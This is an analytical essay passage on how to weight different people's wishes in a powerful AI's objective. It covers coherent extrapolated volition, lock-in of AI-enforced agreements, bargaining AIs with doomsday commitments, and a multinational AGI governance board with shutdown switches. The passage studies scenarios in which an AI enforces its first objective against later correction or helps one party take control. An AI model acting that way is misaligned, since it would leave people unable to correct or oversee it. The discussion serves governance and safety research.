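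This objection is persuasive when the bet is the only source of the gain, as it is with the cake. It also applies to agreements about rules. In an example from *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025), supporters and opponents of an amendment both back a two-thirds voting rule because each side thinks that more than two thirds of the voters agree with it. Support is unanimous, but at least one side must be wrong about what the rule will do. Likewise, A and B might both welcome a formula for changing their shares because each expects to benefit from it.

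Economists have also studied *belief averaging* as a way to combine conflicting beliefs, as in *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020). Averaging would put the chance of a red cake at 50 per cent, so the robot would cut the cake. The weights stay fixed, but the robot has to reject a policy that both principals prefer. That conflict is hard to avoid. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) recounts earlier proofs that if people's beliefs differ, a planner with a single set of beliefs who respects every unanimous preference must follow one person alone. The paper proves a similar result for people who are unsure of their own probabilities.

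### A fixed rule with moving weights

Critch and Russell's theorem counts against constant weights, but not against agreeing on the terms once. Alice and Bob can fix their starting weights, the scales of their utilities, their recorded beliefs and the rule for multiplying the weights. After that, the weights change without further bargaining. The robot's plan doesn't change when it sees a red cake, because the plan already covered that case.

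Such a rule gives A no reason to build a larger army or exaggerate its population, since neither would affect its weight, but A may still gain by interfering with what the agent observes. In Critch's version of the cake story, the bet is on how the colour will look to the robot's sensors, so Alice could win by shining a red light on a green cake. Critch and Russell leave it to future work to model principals who can still act after building the agent.

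Alice and Bob could also keep their weights fixed and bet separately. If the robot cuts the cake in half, they can still stake their halves on the cake's colour, and they would get the same result as with moving weights. They could instead stake less, or not bet at all. For principals who don't fully trust their own forecasts, betting separately is probably safer than letting every observation change how much the agent cares about them. But it works only for things they can hand over, and a principal can't easily hand over its part of what an agent does on everyone's behalf.

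## Shares written into an AI's objective once

Alice and Bob are the only principals of their robot, but an AI powerful enough to reshape the world would affect everyone. Its designers would have to decide whose wishes it should serve and how much weight to give each person. They might have only one chance to decide, because such an AI could keep enforcing its first objective against anyone who later wanted to change it.

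### Whose wishes count

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of superhuman AI, proposed an answer in a 2004 paper called *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. A later version appears in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an article in the online reference work Arbital. The AI would do roughly what the people now alive would want if they knew everything it knew, could think as fast as it could and had more self-control. If a friend asks you for orange juice and you find only lemonade, you bring the lemonade because you think they would choose it if they knew what was there. The AI would try to do the same for everybody, but only where most people's better-informed wishes agreed. If people all wanted to survive but still disagreed about pizza toppings, it would protect them without interfering in their choice of toppings.

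Yudkowsky thinks coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is far too difficult for anyone's first advanced AI. He suggests that rival groups could agree now to implement it later. People can often accept a procedure while disagreeing about what it will produce. Arbital compares such people to two physicists who disagree about the mass of an electron. Neither would let the other program a figure into an AI, and a figure halfway between would satisfy neither, but both might accept an AI that works out the mass from evidence.

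Everyone alive would have equal weight in the AI's objective. Suppose Alice wants the AI to follow only what she would want if she were better informed, and Bob wants the same for himself. Alice needs support from Carol and Dennis, but they have no reason to expect that her wishes would suit them better than Bob's. The obvious proposal for all four is to give everyone equal weight.

The designers would still have to decide who "everyone" is. Yudkowsky considers three reasons for leaving out animals. If protecting animals is right, people's better-informed wishes will protect them anyway. Animals' own extrapolated wishes might be horrifying. And people who don't care about animals might fight for control of the AI rather than share it with them. He notes that the first two would equally allow the AI's builders to leave out the rest of humanity. Only the third is a reason to exclude animals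 but not other people, because animals don't fund the project and can't obstruct it. Who gets a share therefore depends more on who could cause trouble than on whose welfare matters.

The boundary of who counts doesn't exactly follow the ability to cause trouble, because babies and uncontacted tribes count even though they can't obstruct an AI project. Yudkowsky argues that ignoring them would be unkind, that they will live in the world the AI creates, that their relatives might object, and that including them keeps the boundary simple. The dead don't count, although some, such as the mathematician I. J. Good, contributed to the field. The AI could include them later if most people's extrapolated wishes favoured it. Much of the argument depends on simplicity, as it did when Schelling's negotiator retreated to 50 per cent, because designers who made one exception would find it harder to refuse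 the next.

### Other ways to divide the weight

A commenter on the Arbital article replied that this boundary isn't conspicuous enough to end the argument. People could instead give equal weight to every human who has ever lived, or to every creature whose wishes an AI could extrapolate. They could include future generations, or weight people by their current influence. The commenter imagines someone who will become dictator of the world tomorrow and wants to behave decently. The dictator could divide all resources equally among the living or leave everyone's property alone, and people could reasonably object to either.

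The commenter's more damaging objection is that equal weights could lead to conflict. If the AI is shared to make people cooperate, the natural approach is to give each person enough influence that they have no reason to defect. But equal weights would sharply reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator, the people whose cooperation the project needs most.

Suppose a bloc with 5 per cent of the world's people could try to build the AI alone. If the race doesn't end in disaster, the bloc has an even chance of beating its only rival and gaining full control. There is a chance r of a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing. If the value the bloc places on its weight in the AI's objective is proportional to the size of that weight, racing is worth 0.5 × (1 − r), so the bloc will accept a weight of 0.05 only if r is at least 0.9.

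| Weight on offer to the bloc | Lowest chance of disaster at which it accepts, if value is proportional to weight | The same, if value is the square root of weight |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent, its part of the population | 90 per cent | 55 per cent |
| 30 per cent, closer to its influence | 40 per cent | 0 per cent |

Equal weights could therefore satisfy powerful parties who think a race would almost certainly end in disaster, or who can get most of what they want with a small weight. They would not satisfy a party that expects to win safely.

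Economic growth could help with the second condition. Suppose an investor owns 10,000 times the average and AI multiplies the world's wealth by a million. With an equal share, she would be 100 times richer than she is now. The commenter accepts that this would satisfy people who only want happy, normal lives. But many people also care about what happens in the rest of the world, and their wishes compete for resources. If the investor wants as much of the universe as possible to remain wilderness, equal weights would cut her influence by a factor of 10,000.

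### Whether powerful bargainers would accept equality

Negotiations that ended by giving everyone in the world equal weight are hard to find. The IMF's founders, for example, negotiated shares that reflected their power. Heads of state and AI company executives would probably do most of the bargaining over an AI's objective, and any division they agreed on would probably favour them.

The best reply is that the parties would lose much more from a fight for control than from any reasonable division, so they shouldn't risk the fight by haggling. A complicated division gives them more to haggle over and is harder for outsiders to check. If the AI's instructions count everyone equally, an auditor can look for exceptions, but someone could easily hide a favour to one party in a schedule of 200 negotiated weights.

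Equal weights may also be the only proposal that people with little power could unite behind. If some of them hold out for animals, others for their ancestors and others for future generations, they may never form a coalition, and the strongest party will decide without them. This is a good reason for weak parties to support equal weights, but it gives strong parties little reason to agree.

Many countries give citizens equal votes, so powerful people sometimes accept equality. But governments extended the vote partly because they needed ordinary people's work, taxes and military service, and that reason weakens as AI takes over the work. People are more likely to get a promise of equal weights in an AI's objective while governments and companies still need them.

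Yudkowsky partly answered the commenter's objection with a proposal that keeps the equal weights but gives the project's contributors a veto. He imagines a case in which 90 per cent of people, however well informed, would be happy to own artificial beings as slaves. The AI would first work out what everyone's extrapolated wishes recommend. It would then check that plan against the contributors' extrapolated wishes, weighted by how much each had contributed, which could only accept or reject the whole plan. If the plan was rejected, the AI would try again without the parts of people's extrapolated decision-making that would ignore other people's welfare if they had unchecked power. After a second rejection it would shut down. This protects contributors from a future they would find horrifying, but it gives nothing to a contributor who just wants more than an equal share.

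### What happens if people can't agree

Equal weights still don't determine how the AI should settle disagreements. It could use Bostrom's "parliamentary model", in which imaginary delegates bargain and can save their limited influence for the decisions they care about most. Yudkowsky expects this to protect animals even if only a minority cares strongly about them, since few people would gain much by hurting them.

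In the original version of the model, the delegates bargain in the knowledge that if they fail, one of them will become dictator at random. In a note added to the Arbital article in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with pointing out how badly this could go. Suppose 1 per cent of people sincerely want everyone else to suffer, and the suffering they would cause is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. For everyone else, the random choice of a dictator is worth

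0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01,

which is slightly worse than nothing. They would therefore be willing to give the cruel 1 per cent every resource there is in return for a promise to do no harm.

A weight of 1 per cent has become worth 100 per cent, for the same reason that A could claim more water once it could wreck B's wells. If the AI did nothing when talks failed, the cruel minority would have nothing to threaten the others with. People who fix equal weights therefore also have to fix the disagreement outcome, and Yudkowsky agrees that it should not be a random dictator.

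### When the AI enforces the division

Once people have chosen the weights, the AI might keep them in place. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that artificial general intelligence would make it feasible to *lock in* a state of affairs, so that it is very likely to persist for an extremely long time. According to the paper, an institution run by AI could pursue almost any goal for at least millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and let it defend itself.

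The AI would first have to remember the goal. Suppose it checks its record of the agreement once a year, and each copy has a 1 per cent chance of picking up an error between checks. A single copy will probably be corrupt within a century. With three copies, the AI can trust any two that agree and repair the third. The chance that a majority is wrong falls to 0.03 per cent a year with three copies and 0.001 per cent with five. Storing the copies in different places would also keep a local accident from destroying them all.

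An AI could easily remember a 60:40 split, but it would also need to know what the founders meant by it, such as who counts as one of B's people after centuries of migration. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing whole minds, either digital copies of human brains or AI systems that have discussed many hard cases with the founders. Whenever a new case arose, the institution could run several fresh copies, brief them in different ways and take a majority vote. No copy would run long enough for its values to change. A very cautious institution could even forbid any reasoning that might change the copies' values, although this could stop philosophical progress.

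Governments have never lasted anything like as long, but Finnveden and colleagues argue that the usual causes of collapse might disappear.

| What has ended or changed past regimes | Example | Why it might not matter any more |
|---|---|---|
| Invasion | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years | A world government would have no foreign enemies |
| Ageing and death | New leaders changed the ideology of the communist Soviet Union and China | AI systems don't age, and medicine might stop people from ageing |
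| New technology | The printing press helped Protestantism to spread | A dominant institution could keep its lead over any challenger |
| Rebellion | Soldiers join a coup or refuse to stop it | Loyal AI systems could replace the soldiers |

The evidence about ageing is mixed. They cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would have ruled for only four more years without ageing. They are less sure that AI systems would keep their values than that computers could store them, but they think it more likely than not that an institution could prevent any internal drift it wanted to prevent. Their argument assumes that people learn how to give AI systems the goals they intend. If people fail at this and keep building stronger systems, AI systems could end up ruling the world in pursuit of other goals.

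If AI enforcement worked, it would solve the problem that made B start a preventive war. B fought because A's chance of winning was about to rise from 0.60 to 0.90, and the war left A with the equivalent of 50 units a year and B with 30. If the two states could instead build an AI that enforced a 60:40 split and that neither could defeat, A would get 60 and B would get 40, a gain of 10 units a year for each. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that groups with very different values might do the same by designing AI systems to pursue a compromise and giving them the military power to enforce it.

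### Nobody to force a correction

In the earlier example, the 60:40 division lasted only while A's chance of winning a war stayed between 0.50 and 0.70. If neither state can defeat the AI, the division lasts however power shifts between them. The same would be true of a 99:1 division or one based on a mistake.

If an AI had enforced the Colorado River Compact's overoptimistic volumes and the later promise to Mexico, along with their priorities, the upstream states would get no water at an annual flow of 9 million acre-feet. Federal officials have intervened well before flows fell that low, and courts may yet do so. An AI with a fixed objective might have no reason to allow such intervention.

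The least-change rule would not help either, because nobody could leave under such an AI. Britain took back its waters and China helped to found new banks, but Finnveden and colleagues expect that a dominant institution could, with few resources, watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from building a rival or escaping into space. If B's share became worthless, B could not bargain for a better one by threatening to leave.

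The founders might not take permanent mistakes seriously enough. Suppose careless drafting deprives B of 10 units a year for ever. With a discount of 5 per cent a year, everything B loses after the first century is worth

200 × 0.95^100 ≈ 1.2

units today. B's negotiators could therefore gain by giving up all right to correct the mistake after a century in return for 2 units of water now. Their successors would go on losing 10 units every year.

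CEV protects people against some of these mistakes. Arbital discusses what the ancient Greeks should have done if they had invented superintelligence. If they had given it their own values, it might have kept arranging glorious deaths in battle forever. Under CEV, it would have followed what they would have wanted with more knowledge and more time to think, which might have been very different.

But CEV gives much less protection against a mistake about who counts. If ancient Greeks had built the AI and included only citizens, it would have helped their slaves only if the citizens' better-informed wishes favoured it. People born later are in the same position if the AI counts only those alive when it was built. They have to rely on an earlier generation's goodwill, as Jefferson feared, but without his remedy of letting that generation's laws expire.

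### The race to set the objective

The more permanent an objective is, the more the parties will do to influence it. If A and B compete for permanent control of the whole reservoir, the prize is worth 2,000 units in today's terms. In Tullock's model, they would together spend 1,000 units on the contest, or ten years of the reservoir's output. They couldn't spend that much water in a few months, but they could take risks instead, such as skipping safety tests. Fearon's argument about long agreements also implies that each side would hold out for better terms, and one side might finish its own AI during the talks.

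MacAskill and Hadshar (2026), in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, warn that if a project might become a world government, countries outside it may steal its models, cut corners on safety or attack its facilities. They therefore suggest offering these countries large benefits and credible assurances that the project will respect their sovereignty. But a project with superhuman AI could be far stronger than A ever was, so outsiders would have even less reason to believe its promises. Writing those promises into the AI's objective could make them more credible, provided that outsiders could inspect the objective and trust the AI to follow it.

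Who wins may matter less than the rivals think. *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad*, an online essay, argues that any winner would be much better than none. Its author's best guess is that the vast majority of people, including bad actors, would want to fill the world with happy and fulfilled beings.

Suppose B values its own victory at 100, A's victory at 80 and a disaster at 0. If a race gives each state an even chance but carries a 20 per cent risk of disaster, racing is worth 0.8 × 90 = 72 to B, so B would rather let A win safely. If A's victory is worth nothing to B, racing is worth 40 and B will race. B's choice depends on what it believes about A, and the essay's author has no confident model of whose extrapolated values would turn out well. A government that has feared its rival for decades would need more than a best guess before letting that rival win.

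AI systems that bargain for their principals could also commit to incompatible demands. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, describes two AIs that can each bind a successor to demand 60 per cent of something. If neither can immediately verify what the other has done, both may bind their successors, and the demands will total 120 per cent. Schelling's bargainers had the same problem when their letters crossed. Each AI could announce that it will withdraw its demand if the other's is incompatible, but the other could exploit this by demanding more.

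The group's research agenda concerns agreements that would make such conflicts less destructive. In one example, two AIs are bargaining over a successor's values, with one demanding 50 per cent and the other 80. If they deadlocked, both would try to take over, and one would also trigger a doomsday device. Each could add an instruction not to use the device if the other has added a matching instruction. Both would then be better off without having to agree on a fair division. But each might demand more if it expected a less destructive conflict, so neither would want to take part unless it was confident that the other wouldn't raise its demands.

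### An objective that governors can change

An AI doesn't have to enforce one division forever. Finnveden and colleagues point out that an institution could resist all changes except those made through approved routes, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. Its founders could also make it more stable gradually, perhaps planning for a few decades at first. Fixed shares would then determine who can change the AI's objective.

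MacAskill and Hadshar consider a similar arrangement. They expect the first project that builds artificial general intelligence to give its governing board the final say over the AI's constitution, the document that sets out how it should behave. If the AI then improved very quickly, the board could become a world government in practice. The project might automate more than 99 per cent of the economy, build an army and disarm other countries without bloodshed. They argue that this is likely enough to affect how people should design such a project, but leave open which design would be best overall.

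Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a companion note by MacAskill, describes in detail a possible board modelled on Intelsat. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany.

| Owners | Part of the project |
|---|---|
| United States | 52 per cent |
| The other eight founding members | 15 per cent in total |
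| All countries that keep to the project's rules | 10 per cent, half of it in equal amounts and half in proportion to population |
| Later buyers, including companies | 23 per cent |

Votes would be proportional to ownership, except that companies would have no votes. A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founding members. These decisions would include limits on what the AI's constitution may say, when to release a model and any change to the treaty.

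The nine founders together have 67 per cent, just over two thirds. Everyone except the United States has at most 48 per cent combined, so the United States could block any major decision. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent and the rule counted only shares with votes, the United States would have 52 of 77, or 67.5 per cent. It could then reach two thirds alone, and the only remaining check would be its need for the consent of five other founders. The note's draft treaty includes the two-thirds vote but leaves out the founders' consent, so anyone who used the draft would need to add it.

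MacAskill defends the American majority mainly because it makes the project feasible, since the United States leads in AI and would otherwise probably dominate the technology alone. He admits that the choice of founders is unjust to most of the world's population. The proposal is close to what the commenter on CEV recommended, since it gives the strongest party enough influence to keep it from leaving. Only 5 per cent of the ownership gives each person equal weight.

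The other founders would get physical protection as well as votes. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, and every founding government would have access to shutdown switches for the data centres. If the technology allowed it, the project would encrypt its models and give each founder a part, so that nobody could use them without the consent of two thirds of the founders. These safeguards resemble the concrete weir that A and B could build, because they don't depend on American goodwill. But shutting down the data centres would hurt every member, so the United States might break a rule, expecting the others to forgive it.

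MacAskill and Hadshar use a simple model to explain why several governments are safer than one. If each democratic leader has a 20 per cent chance of wanting to turn the project into an autocracy, and four leaders would have to cooperate to do it, the chance that all four want to is 0.2⁴, or 0.16 per cent. This calculation holds only if the leaders' chances are independent and a takeover requires four of them. Under the voting rules in the companion note, one leader could control every decision that needs only a simple majority.

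A commenter on the note, damc4, doubts that government control would be much safer than control by a private company. Democratic institutions have worked to some extent, but nobody has tested them when officials could seize so much power so quickly. The commenter would prefer to train AI across many small computers with many owners, but concedes that this may not yet be possible. With such a system, no board would hold all the power, but the owners would still need some way to agree on what the AI should do.

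### Votes when populations can multiply

MacAskill and Hadshar want each country to have a fixed share of the votes because advanced AI could make it easy to multiply populations. A country might create digital citizens, or grow children in artificial wombs and have robots raise them. If country A has 60 million people and country B has 40 million, and B doubles its population every year, B will outnumber A after one year.

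| Years | B's population | B's part of the votes if votes follow population | B's part if votes are fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 million | 40 per cent | 40 per cent |
| 1 | 80 million | 57 per cent | 40 per cent |
| 5 | 1.3 billion | 96 per cent | 40 per cent |
| 10 | 41 billion | 99.9 per cent | 40 per cent |

If votes followed population, A would have to increase its own population as quickly as B did to keep its majority. This is a better argument for fixed shares than the ordinary dispute over a census, because B could create real people instead of adding false ones to the count.

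They also reject equal votes for every country. About 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as many votes per person as the United States, which would be undemocratic and discourage the Americans from joining. They prefer votes that roughly match population at the start and then stay fixed.

But they admit that fixed shares could eventually become very disproportionate. After ten years in the example, each of A's people would have about 1,000 times as much voting power as each of B's. Whether that is unfair depends on why B grew. If B created billions of people only to win votes, counting them would reward that tactic. If they are people with lives and interests of their own, as the children of immigrants are, it is hard to justify giving them almost no say. The project could let votes follow population up to a limit of, say, 1 per cent a year, but every country would then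 have a reason to grow by the full 1 per cent.

The same problem affects equal weights in an AI's objective. A rule that gives equal weight to everyone alive has to specify when people are counted. If the AI counts everyone alive at any given time, B can gain weight by creating people who share its values. If it counts only those alive at the start, nobody can gain weight this way, but everyone born later has none.

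Fixing each country's votes also doesn't stop factions within a country from multiplying. Ebenezer Dukakis, another commenter on the note, points out that the fastest-growing faction in a democracy could take control of its government. In B, such a faction could win all of the country's 40 per cent. Dukakis adds that people often agree more with like-minded foreigners than with their opponents at home, so national elections could become part of one worldwide contest. Several governments might then fail together, and the chance that four leaders all wanted autocracy could be much higher than 0.16 per cent.

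MacAskill and Hadshar would limit the damage by making the arrangement temporary. They think people will design a better one with more thought and help from advanced AI. In the draft treaty, members would have to agree on permanent terms within five years of developing artificial general intelligence or by 2045, whichever came first.

A temporary arrangement reduces the pressure to get everything right at first, but it moves the hardest negotiation to a time when power may be much less equal. The members would also need to decide in advance what happens if they miss the deadline. If the old votes stayed in force, the United States could keep its 52 per cent by rejecting every alternative. If they lapsed, the outcome would depend on who controlled the AI and the data centres, half of which would be in the United States.
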